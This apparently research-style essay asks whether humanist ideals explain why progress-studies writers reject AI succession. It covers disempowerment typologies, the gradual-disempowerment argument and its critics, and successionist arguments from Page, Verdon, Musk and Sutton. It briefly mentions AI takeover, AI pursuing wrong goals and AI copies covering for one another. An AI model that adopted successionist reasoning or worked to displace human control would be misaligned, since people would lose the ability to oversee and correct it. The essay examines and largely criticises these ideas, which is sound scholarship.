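# Humanist progress ideals and the acceptance of AI succession

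## Progress studies, AI succession and human disempowerment

Progress studies is a loose community of writers, economists, scientists and founders who study scientific, technological and economic progress and want more of it. Most defend technology by arguing that it improves human lives and gives people more choices. Some other technology enthusiasts would accept artificial intelligence (AI) as humanity's successor, and a few would welcome it. AI succession here means AI taking humanity's place as the main bearer of civilisation, whether or not any humans survive.

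Both camps like technology, so that cannot explain why they disagree. One possible explanation is humanism, here meaning the view that progress is good because, and to the extent that, it helps human beings flourish. Someone who wants progress for people's sake has an obvious reason to dread a future that belongs to machines, however impressive the machines are, but someone who wants it for another reason may not.

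### Where progress studies came from

The name "progress studies" dates from July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Many scholars already studied parts of the subject, but they seldom went to the same conferences or worked on shared problems. Sociologists, for example, studied how networks find talent, while economists studied why some firms produce two or three times as much as others in the same industry. Hardly anyone was asking why Silicon Valley arose in California rather than Japan or Boston, or whether a government or philanthropist could deliberately create something like it.

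Cowen and Collison compared progress studies to medicine rather than biology because they wanted it to guide action as well as explain. They thought faster progress mattered because its gains compound. If living standards rise by 1 per cent a year, children end up about 35 per cent better off than their parents, and at 3 per cent a year they end up about two and a half times better off. They argued that this work deserved funding because it could improve human well-being. Their 2019 essay does not mention AI. At the time, nobody needed to ask what they would think of progress that continued without people, and specifying "human" well-being added little.

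The essay quickly found readers. Collison keeps a list of responses on a personal website, which include a new magazine, *Works in Progress*, and a talk by Jason Crawford. Crawford later founded the organisation Roots of Progress and wrote *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which presents a philosophy of progress based on humanism and agency.

Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is an exchange of letters about how the progress movement differs from effective altruism (EA, which tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources). In it, Crawford lists the movement's members as libertarian-leaning advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", right-leaning believers in "American dynamism", campaigners for more housing, reformers of scientific institutions, and environmentalists who put their trust in technology.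 They all think science, technology and economic growth are good and that there should be more of them, but Crawford reports less agreement on the moral foundations. Crawford's own position is a kind of enlightened egoism that rejects both utilitarianism and altruism, whereas Cowen, in a January 2023 interview with Jon Baskin for the magazine *The Point*, claimed to be "two-thirds utilitarian". Belonging to the movement is therefore not enough to show that a writer is a humanist, which requires evidence about that particular writer.

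### What humanity would lose

Agency here means people's ability, individually or together, to choose their aims and shape their future. Human disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, though people might survive it and live comfortably. It could happen through a handover, which is a deliberate transfer of that control to AI. The recipient would presumably be a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. People could also lose control without choosing to, either because AI systems seized it or because human influence gradually disappeared.

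In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two senses of "power". "Power over" a person is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life. Being under someone else's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the team.

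Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the power to find food and shelter, form friendships and make meaningful lives. In disenfranchisement, humans lose every channel of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, from a worldwide vote to the whims of a single dictator. A person could be wholly disenfranchised without noticing it in daily life.

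Domination always has a loser, but one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may grow rich and influential, and the patients gain power too, since healthy people can do more. AI could likewise become far more capable without humans becoming less so. Bales points out that the quick argument from "AI gains power" to "humans lose it" switches between these two senses of "power". Progress writers often want very capable AI, and they can also dread disempowerment without contradicting themselves, at least until someone shows that capable AI would cause it. It might, since AI systems could take scarce resources that people need, or use their capabilities to remake the world in ways that suit people badly.

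In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, without mentioning a thing under control. They observe that most writing on AI concerns losing control of the AI itself, in the sense that nobody can restrain it. They are more worried about people losing control of what they care about, from the food supply to friendship, and they argue that disruption alone could cause this, without any AI taking charge. They also hold that control comes in levels. Someone who decides what to plant, whom to marry and how to spend the afternoon controls those things, even if no human has any say in whether the species settles other planets.

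According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. AI doing a job that people used to do is therefore not disempowerment in itself. Neither is delegation, even on a vast scale, so long as people can still challenge the decisions and take back the authority. Handing power to AI would be a much smaller step if people kept an effective right to reverse it.

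### Four outcomes

People who argue about AI catastrophe often have different catastrophes in mind. Collier complains that when people discuss "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI causes an existential disaster, one speaker means human extinction and another means a future in which AI overlords confine humans to Earth as "a lush nature preserve". At least four possible futures need separate names.

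The bleakest outcome is extinction without a successor, in which everyone dies and nothing that comes afterwards has a life of any value. Rob Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Problem* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, because it would very probably pursue the wrong goals. The standard example is a machine that turns the whole planet, people included, into paper clips, leaving no one, human or otherwise, who could value them.

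In replacement by valuable heirs, humans are also gone, but the AIs that remain are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. They might, for example, be machine minds settled around another star, who argue about mathematics, grow fond of one another and keep a store of human DNA and books. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments that speakers give about AI risk, records a similar suggestion that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, preserving something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ends.

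An outside observer could not tell these two futures apart. They differ in whether the machines are conscious, or whether their interests matter for some other reason, and philosophers have not settled how to find out. Two people might therefore classify the same future differently. A person can also recoil from AI succession out of doubt about machine minds, without any special attachment to humans.

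In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) fears that a handover to AI would leave people as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. A family might have a house by a lake, excellent health at the age of 110 and no need to work. When they write to the AI about the size of the human population or what is happening on Mars, it replies politely, but their views don't change what it does. In Bales's terms, the family is completely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether it is also dominated depends on whether the AI's power is legitimate. The basketball coach example is awkward for supporters of a handover because the team agreed to the coach, and Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from.

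The last of these is government by humans, in which AI may do most of the work but people set its aims and can change them. Suppose an AI plans a country's power grid, voters dislike the pylons, and the legislature rejects the plan. The legislature's decision stands, even if it is foolish and the AI advised against it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, and its backers range from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Future of Life Institute. But humans would also be in charge if a small group used AI to seize power from everyone else, a danger Bales mentions and sets aside. Nearly all people would then lose their influence, even though humanity as a whole kept it. Government by humans here means that influence is also widely spread among people.

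| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do people steer? | Are there AI heirs whose lives matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without an heir | No | No | No |
| Replacement by valuable heirs | No | No | Yes |
| Comfort without control | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Government by humans | Yes | Yes | No; AIs may matter, but they have not taken over |

AI succession can mean replacement or comfort without control. Successionism is the view that succession would be good or acceptable, not merely likely. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in Émile Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), defines successionists more narrowly, as people who see AI as our rightful heir and would hand it the world even if that meant human extinction. Torres objects that the label obscures a related group, who reject succession by separate AIs but want transformed humans, merged with machines or uploaded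 to computers, to supplant the biological species. Where this group fits among the four outcomes depends on whether an uploaded person is still one of us.

### The explanation as a claim that could be false

The explanation under test is that writers who value progress for the sake of human beings and their agency will see both the replacement of humans by valuable successors and a comfortable future without human control as catastrophes, while writers who value progress on other grounds will not. Extinction without a successor is a poor test of this explanation because successionists have no more reason to want it than anyone else.

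The claim depends on valuing both human flourishing and human agency. Humanism is enough to condemn replacement, because no humans remain to flourish. It is not obviously enough to condemn the house by the lake, where people may be flourishing by every measure except their say in the future. A humanist who cares only about health, pleasure and long life could gladly accept the house. To call that future a catastrophe, one has to think that agency is part of flourishing or matters alongside it. Cowen seems to hold both values. When Baskin asked what technology is for, Cowen's answer included realising human potential, protecting autonomy and giving people choice.

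Cowen's comments also show how easily a forecast can be mistaken for a value judgement. In the same interview, he said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world, arguing that a language model does not think and cannot act on the physical world in the way such a disaster requires. He said this before the release of GPT-4, and his reasons are less convincing now. But his answer addressed only whether the disaster would happen, not how bad it would be if it did. If a progress writer is calm because they don't expect the outcome, their calm is not evidence against the explanation. The relevant evidence would be how they judge the outcome on the assumption that it happens.

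Such judgements are hard to find in practice. *Why They Disagree* treats the question of whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor as a mix of disagreements about what will happen and about what would be good. It counts 20 chains of optimistic argument on this question. Five speakers make six of them, arguing that superintelligence will solve the existential threats humanity already faces, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. A humanist could accept every step of these arguments. Four speakers make another four, arguing that AI will carry Earth-origin life beyond Earth, which comes closer to a view about who or what should succeed humanity. A tally of optimists and pessimists would put both kinds of argument in the same group.

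Several findings would count against the explanation. The most direct would be a progress writer who plainly values human flourishing and human agency, considers replacement or permanent comfort without control, and finds it acceptable. One such writer might be an exception, but a dozen would refute the first half of the claim. The second half, that people with other values will not see a catastrophe, is more vulnerable because there are many other values. A utilitarian who counts the welfare of every kind of mind equally might still think a handover reckless. The Congress of Christian Leaders may want humans in charge for reasons that have more to do with God than with progress. If people like these condemn succession as firmly as humanist progress writers do, humanism may be one of several sufficient reasons for alarm, and its absence would explain much less.

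The explanation would also be weaker if something else distinguished the camps better, such as temperament, which Crawford suspects lies behind much of the difference between the progress movement and effective altruism. It becomes circular if the only evidence of a writer's humanism is that the writer objects to AI succession, because humanists would then object by definition and no case could count against the claim. Evidence of a writer's values has to come from elsewhere, ideally from what the writer said progress was for before anyone asked about AI.

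## What progress writers mean by human progress

Jason Crawford's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* is a book-length account of what he thinks progress is for. Much of it concerns farming, disease and nature, so it shows his values apart from any debate about AI. Crawford published it online as a series of essays, posted the last chapter in October 2025, and announced that December that MIT Press would publish a revised version. He defines techno-humanism as valuing science, technology and industry on humanist grounds, so a techno-humanist would have no reason to want an invention that made the economy bigger but everyone's life worse.

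### Progress as growing agency

The manifesto's second chapter opens with *The Surrender of the Gods, part 1*, in which Crawford retells the history of technology as a history of agency. Early humans ate what they happened to find, moved on when it ran out and spent their lives with the group they grew up in. Farming let people choose what grew and where to live, though a frost could still ruin them. Engines, chemistry and medicine then made people much less dependent on luck. Crawford writes that the Black Death killed 30 per cent or more of the population where it spread, the 1918 flu about 3 per cent and covid about 0.3 per cent.

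People once thought it impious to interfere with such things. In 1722 a London clergyman preached that inoculating against smallpox usurped God's right to send disease. The gods of Crawford's title are chance and nature, which surrender as people take control of their own lives. In *Jason Crawford on how technology expands human choice and control*, a podcast episode from the Foresight Institute, he defines progress as the expansion of human agency. He would extend that agency even to the climate, with a "thermostat for the Earth" that would let people control the climate instead of only stopping it from changing.

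Crawford's reply to critics of farming bears directly on a comfortable future without human control. Some writers call farming a mistake, because hunter-gatherers probably worked less than the first farmers and ate better. Crawford accepts much of the evidence, but replies that even if hunter-gatherers enjoyed their lives, they had no way to preserve that way of life when the climate or the population changed. The family in the house by the lake is in much the same position. Its life may be better than anyone's before it, but the family could do nothing if the AI's plans changed.

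Crawford also responds to the writer Alvin Toffler, who predicted in 1965 that technological change would come too fast for people to cope with. Crawford thinks people's ability to cope has grown faster still, and gives the ozone layer as an example. The chemicals that damaged it acted on an invisible gas miles overhead, and the harm included skin cancers decades later. Victorians would probably not have noticed the extra cancers. Twentieth-century scientists traced the cause, and governments agreed to phase out almost all the chemicals.

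Samuel Butler raised the other fear in 1863, when he warned that people were becoming slaves to their machines and urged them to destroy every one. Crawford answers that if this is slavery, a peasant is a slave to the soil, and that it is better to depend on systems we designed than on luck. This answer works well for looms, which have no aims of their own, but less well for an AI that sets its own goals. People who depended on such an AI would be depending on another agent's decisions, which is much closer to what Butler feared.

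### Whose flourishing counts

Saying that progress should serve people leaves open whether anything else matters. In *The Surrender of the Gods, part 2*, Crawford defends what he calls radical anthropocentrism, the view that rivers and forests matter because people use them and find them beautiful, and that animal welfare matters because people sympathise with animals and hate to see them suffer. He describes animal welfare as a luxury that technology and wealth allow people to buy, as when shoppers pay extra for free-range eggs. Crawford considers this the only consistent view of nature that deserves the name "humanism", but admits that many colleagues disagree, some because they give moral weight to all sentient experience and others because they believe the Earth belongs to God.

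The chapter does not discuss AI. But if AI heirs mattered only in the way the chapter says animals do, their value would depend on human sympathy. A machine civilisation, however happy, would then be worth nothing once the last human died, because nobody would be left to sympathise with it.

Crawford's case against valuing nature for its own sake does not extend to AI, however. He argues that nature is not one thing with goals or desires, since what helps the zebra harms the lion, and that nobody can reach an agreement with it. An AI might well have goals and might keep an agreement. Someone could therefore accept Crawford's argument about nature and still think that an AI's interests count.

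The manifesto also gives a different reason for caring about humans. Crawford, in *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, calls for reverence towards humanity and writes that "no entity in the universe deserves it more". The chapter praises people for explaining the world from quarks to clusters of galaxies, criticising their own ideas, building on the work of the dead, and caring for strangers and even other species. But an AI that did physics, criticised its own theories and cared about others would have some claim to the same reverence, and perhaps a stronger one if it did all this better than people. A successionist could accept most of the ode and apply it to humanity's AI successors. Crawford's anthropocentrism rules this out far more than his admiration for human abilities does.

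In the 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, Crawford explained why he calls himself neither a utilitarian nor an altruist. He denies that there is any universal utility function, a single scale on which to add up everyone's good, and holds that each agent has its own. In his view, people's values overlap because they are the same kind of biological creature, so nearly all of them want life, health and happiness. They cooperate and trade because they share these values and because deals can benefit both sides. Crawford wants progress because he wants to live in a world that has it, and he wants the same for everyone he cares about, now or in the future.

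This outlook rules out one common argument for successionism. A utilitarian might argue that humans should make way for machines because a galaxy of contented machines would contain more welfare than humans ever could. That argument depends on adding up everyone's welfare, and Crawford says there is no such total. But the same outlook makes it hard to say that an AI would be doing wrong by its own standards if it took over, because it would have its own utility function, just as people do. Crawford can offer excellent reasons to resist succession, but they apply only to humans and to anyone else who cares what happens to future humans.

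### Five other accounts of what progress is for

Crawford takes his definition of humanism from *Enlightenment Now*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker. He quotes Pinker's description of it as "the goal of maximizing human flourishing", where flourishing includes life, health, happiness, freedom, knowledge, love and richness of experience. Human extinction would end all seven, but the family by the lake might keep six of them and much of their freedom, since they could still choose their friends, hobbies and religion. A reader could therefore accept Pinker's list without thinking that humanity has to direct civilisation. Pinker also notes that humanism, despite its name, does not exclude the flourishing of animals, so his version is less restrictive than Crawford's and might also include the flourishing of machines.

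Tyler Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) is a moral argument for economic growth. Cowen argues that societies should grow as fast as they can sustain, counting things like leisure and a clean environment as part of wealth, while treating human rights as close to absolute. He believes in many different goods, and he values growth because he thinks it supports most of them as it compounds over generations. He also refuses to discount people's well-being merely because they will live far in the future. The rights he defends would forbid killing off humanity to make room for AI. They offer less guidance on a gradual and peaceful succession, and if AIs had lives that could go well or badly, it isn't obvious why his argument about the distant future would exclude them.

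The physicist David Deutsch describes people as "universal explainers", beings that can create new explanations with no fixed limit on what they can understand. Crawford uses the phrase to praise humans, but Deutsch counts any universal explainer as a person, whether it is made of cells or silicon. A civilisation of AIs with this ability could carry on the growth of knowledge that Deutsch prizes. Killing the existing people would still be terrible. But if they died out peacefully over several centuries and left artificial people behind, Deutsch's view offers much less reason than Crawford's to call it a catastrophe.

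In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which uses strongly human-centred language. Fortune (2023) quotes Andreessen's claim that people "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Jones (2023) quotes another line, "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", and reports Andreessen's belief that the population could reach 50 billion and keep rising as people settle other planets. But the line about mastery is a prediction, and we can't tell from it how much Andreessen would mind if it proved false. His firm's summary of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023) describes technology as a force for growth, progress and abundance, all of which a machine economy might also have in plenty.

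The AI researcher Richard Ngo also worries that Andreessen's manifesto draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who expects humans to lose control and welcomes this. Land influenced effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Ngo agrees with Andreessen about the record of technology and individual liberty. But he calls his own view techno-humanism, a word he takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, because he thinks people now need to put more effort into understanding what they value and making sure technology promotes it.

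Ngo's techno-humanism differs from Crawford's on who matters. One of Ngo's main complaints about technological progress so far is factory farming, and he also worries about artificial minds that people leave outside their circle of concern. By Crawford's standard, this is hardly humanism. Although Ngo cares about machines for their own sake, he insists that humans stay in control, because humanity has plenty of time and space but no way to start again if it loses control. He would welcome AIs as wise teachers and mentors, provided that they did not override human judgement.

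Most of these writers never explicitly judged a future in which valuable successors replace humans, or one in which humans live comfortably but without control. The verdicts below are what their stated values imply.

| Writer | What matters in the end | Replacement by valuable heirs | Comfort without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | Human flourishing and human agency | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
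| Pinker | Human flourishing, of which freedom is one part | Great loss | Partial loss |
| Cowen | Many human goods, within human rights | Unclear if it happens peacefully | Bad, since people lose autonomy |
| Deutsch | Persons of any kind, and the growth of knowledge | Acceptable if nobody kills or coerces anyone | Bad if people stop solving problems |
| Andreessen | Growth, abundance and human mastery | Unclear | Unclear, since he rules it out in advance |
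| Ngo | Human values, including concern for other minds | Loss, though the heirs would matter | Loss |

Only Crawford and Ngo clearly reject both outcomes. They disagree about animals and machines, but both consider agency important.

### How institutions could stop serving people

Crawford thinks technology is good partly because it has been increasing people's agency for thousands of years. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such a trend may not continue, since economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed them. AI could end that need without rebelling or seizing anything.

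Kulveit and colleagues observe that modern institutions give people much of what they want. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee whenever they like, thanks to thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas who mostly want to earn a living. People influence this system deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose between brands. They also influence it because it cannot run without their work and their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending, largely by the same people who do the work, makes up around 70 per cent.

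The paper then argues that AI weakens both kinds of influence. Workers whom nobody needs have little to gain by striking, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. Students stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, which speeds up the switch to AI. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look encouraging.

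The economics is easy to see in a standard formula for output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is productivity, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, workers receive the share 1−α of everything the economy produces. If machines take over more tasks, α rises towards 1, the workers' share shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches Y = A × K. Crawford uses this formula in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* to explain why growth could speed up so much, since the number of people would no longer limit it. Kulveit and colleagues also start from an economy that no longer needs labour, but ask why it would keep making things people want, such as coffee.

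Their argument about governments is similar. Rulers have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue, come closest to an exception. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that ran on AI could need its people even less, because AI would supply the police and the clerks as well as the revenue. Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that spread among AIs would not need healthy human believers.

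AI would also be better at pursuing bad incentives that already exist, such as the profit in addictive media. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect one institution to make up for the failure of another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People can still buy coffee, but they now depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. This gives the state more economic leverage over them and one less reason to listen to them. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, similarly argues that powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people.

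The final step is disempowerment, which could be relative or absolute, and either would be bad by Crawford's values. In the relative version, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are artistically more vibrant than ever but have little power within the states around them. In the absolute version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and humanity might die out.

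The weakest part of the argument is its evidence, which is mostly historical comparisons. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a healthy democracy, so strong institutions can evidently survive when the state depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army. No state has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so nobody knows how such a state would behave.

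*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) identifies another assumption common to several gradual scenarios, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This could be wrong, because if institutions decayed badly enough, chip factories and power grids might fail too, and AI progress could stall while people still had some bargaining power. That would make steady disempowerment less likely, but a humanist would not welcome such a future either.

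### Humanity as a board of directors

Crawford replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* by name and begins by agreeing about the danger. He fears that people will cede their agency to AI, "letting it think for us, decide for us, live for us", and compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after fat, complacent humans and hide the truth from them. He calls that world dystopian even though its humans are perfectly comfortable, which is good evidence that he values agency as well as comfort.

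Crawford thinks AI could greatly increase people's power. Americans already use energy at about a hundred times the rate a labourer's muscles can supply it, and he imagines every person also having a hundred AI assistants for mental work. People would move up into management. A software engineer would lead a team of virtual programmers, and far more people could run a business. Once AI could do the chief executive's job too, humanity would become "the board of directors for the economy and the world", choosing the goals and judging whether the AIs had met them.

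Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee so much work at such speed. Crawford answers roughly as he answered Toffler, that technology also helps people deal with the changes it brings. AI can monitor events, make predictions and explain laws that most people already can't understand without paying a lawyer. One AI can test code that another has written, or several can debate a plan in front of AI judges. Crawford recognises that copies of the same model might cover for one another, so he wants people to use many different models. He also thinks designers have to deliberately design AI to support people's agency. For example, students who let ChatGPT do their homework without guidance learn less and do worse in exams, while students who use it with good teaching can learn more.

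In a March 2026 essay, Crawford reports that coding agents have already turned engineers into managers, much as the manifesto predicted. When he ran three or four agents at once, he was fully occupied reviewing their work and deciding what came next. In a few weeks he had a to-do list app, a monitor for his organisation's websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter. He would not have had time to program any of them himself, so his agency plainly grew.

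In the same essay, Crawford expects whole teams of agents within a year or so. One agent would interview a client who had only a vague idea, others would design and write the program, and still others would check it. The human would then be a customer instead of a manager. Customers' power depends on having money to spend, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that most people would still have that money.

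Crawford's reply addresses whether people could understand and check what AIs do, but not why institutions would keep obeying people they no longer needed. A real board of directors can dismiss a chief executive because it has the legal power to do so and the courts will enforce it. Crawford says that humans "will still be owners" and relies on law enforcement to stop rogue AIs, but both depend on a state that still has reason to protect people. Even with such a state, ownership may not be enough to keep people in power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

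Crawford could strengthen his reply with his own example of the ozone layer. People who see a danger coming can agree on rules before it overwhelms them. While institutions still need human workers, people could use that leverage to secure lasting rights to vote, own property and inspect what AIs do. They could also have their own AIs defend those rights. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures, including compulsory human oversight, limits on what AIs may own, and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.

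They are less confident that the restrictions would last. Any limit on AI means giving up some profit or military strength, so companies have a reason to evade it, and countries that reject it may overtake those that adopt it. Phasing out a few chemicals required giving up far less. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people could maintain such rules when their rivals gained by breaking them. The long history of growing agency that Crawford describes can't settle that question, because people were still doing most of the work throughout that history.

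## Arguments for accepting AI as humanity's successor

Crawford and Kulveit disagree about whether people could stay in charge of a world full of capable AI, but both would like them to. Successionists think people should be willing to give way to AI. They have at least four arguments, which appeal to the direction the universe is heading, the impossibility of stopping AI, the better lives AIs could have, and AIs' descent from us. The same speaker often uses several of these arguments at once, but they depend on different premises, so refuting one does not refute the others.

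### Intelligence as the direction of the universe

The best-known version of the argument comes from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who argued with Elon Musk about the future of machine minds at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Musk retold the quarrel in a December 2026 interview, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published in translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). By his account, he said people must make sure that humans still existed and that machine consciousness was not all that remained, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours their own species as a racist favours their own race. Musk calls this the last straw that led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight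 to Google.

Page's side of the argument survives mainly in other people's memories, so any full version is a reconstruction:

1. Over billions of years the universe has produced increasingly intelligent things, of which humans are the latest.
2. AI is the next step in this process and will go much further than humans can.
3. Whatever carries the process forward is good.
4. People should therefore welcome AI, even if it takes their place.

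In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec had described much the same future, in which intelligent machines outgrow their makers and eventually displace them.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that whatever carries the process forward is good. The earlier steps only describe what has happened and predict what will happen next. Page's phrase "natural and desirable" combines the description with the value judgment, but many natural processes are undesirable. Stars burn out and most species go extinct, and the fact that this is natural gives us no reason to speed it up. A successionist could reply that intelligence or consciousness is valuable in itself, so more of it is better. That may be true, but then the history of the universe is irrelevant, because we would have just as much reason to build AI if intelligence or consciousness had been declining all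 along.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 and put this idea at its centre. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, reports that Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Verdon has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a stronger statement from an e/acc website: "we have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

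"Faith" is a fair word for it, since the universe's past behaviour gives Verdon's followers no reason to side with it. But many people who like e/acc may only like its call to build AI fast. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in a social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers as "patron saints", despite promising that people would always be the masters of technology. We can't infer much from this about what either man would think of a world without humans.

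Musk's position on AI succession has become the hardest to classify. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reproduces the post and some reactions to it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to be talking about a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the post as a new version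 of his old warning and notes that he still has concerns about AI safety.

Read literally, Musk's post implies that if humanity is only a bootloader, it has succeeded once the operating system is running. He didn't say that humanity was only a bootloader. He had once hoped it wasn't, but he now sounded cheerful about the possibility.

His later interviews make his position less clear. On 20 October, in another conversation that 虎嗅网 translated, he doubted that people could keep final control over machines a million times more capable than themselves, and compared their likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Someone could make this forecast whether or not they thought the outcome would be good. Asked in the December interview whether the bootloader idea was a tragedy or a law of nature, he replied that machine intelligence would outweigh the biological kind by a factor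 of millions or more, but that humans should not leave the stage because of it.

Musk wants people to stay on as a backstop, partly because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans have proved tough enough for Earth. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026) calls this an engineering reason rather than a sentimental one. It would no longer hold if the machines turned out to be reliable. According to 虎嗅网, Musk wants his companies to spread "human consciousness" through the universe, but 凤凰网 has only "consciousness", which machines might spread without us.

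But Musk also said he would most like the future in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs protect people and help them flourish. He praised a suggestion he had heard years earlier at a conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should aim to maximise the freedom of action of all humanity, which is consistent with Crawford's views. Musk's forecast stays fairly steady across these statements while his values vary, so one post is not enough to classify him.

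### Succession as inevitable

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and helped develop reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is coming whatever anyone thinks of it:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
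2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. Succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is therefore inevitable.

Patel agreed with all of it. The predictions about research look the safest. The claim that intelligence always brings power is less certain, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. However, the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the one Sutton has in mind. Countries can also reach an agreement without a single authority over them, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that limits on AI would be harder to keep, but Sutton's conclusion requires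 them to be nearly impossible to keep.

Even if Sutton is right, the conclusion is still only a forecast, and in the interview Sutton mostly treated it as one, saying that succession could go well or badly. Sutton (2026) went further in *The future of AI*, a February talk at UCLA. The abstract describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case", Sutton writes, "it should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

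The argument moves from "will happen" to "should happen" at the words "in which case". Death is also inevitable, and many people prepare for it by making a will, but few of them embrace it. If nobody can prevent succession, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and people would do better to work on making it go well. But a person could accept this and still think succession will be the worst thing that ever happens.

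Sutton has other reasons for pride. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building one would be a triumph for that project. Sutton also divides the history of the universe into four stages: stars formed from dust, then planets, then life, and now designed beings. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Two parents can make an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. Designers who understood an artificial mind could change it deliberately, and much faster. The arrival of designed beings may be very important, but that doesn't make it good, and Sutton is again inferring value from the history of the universe.

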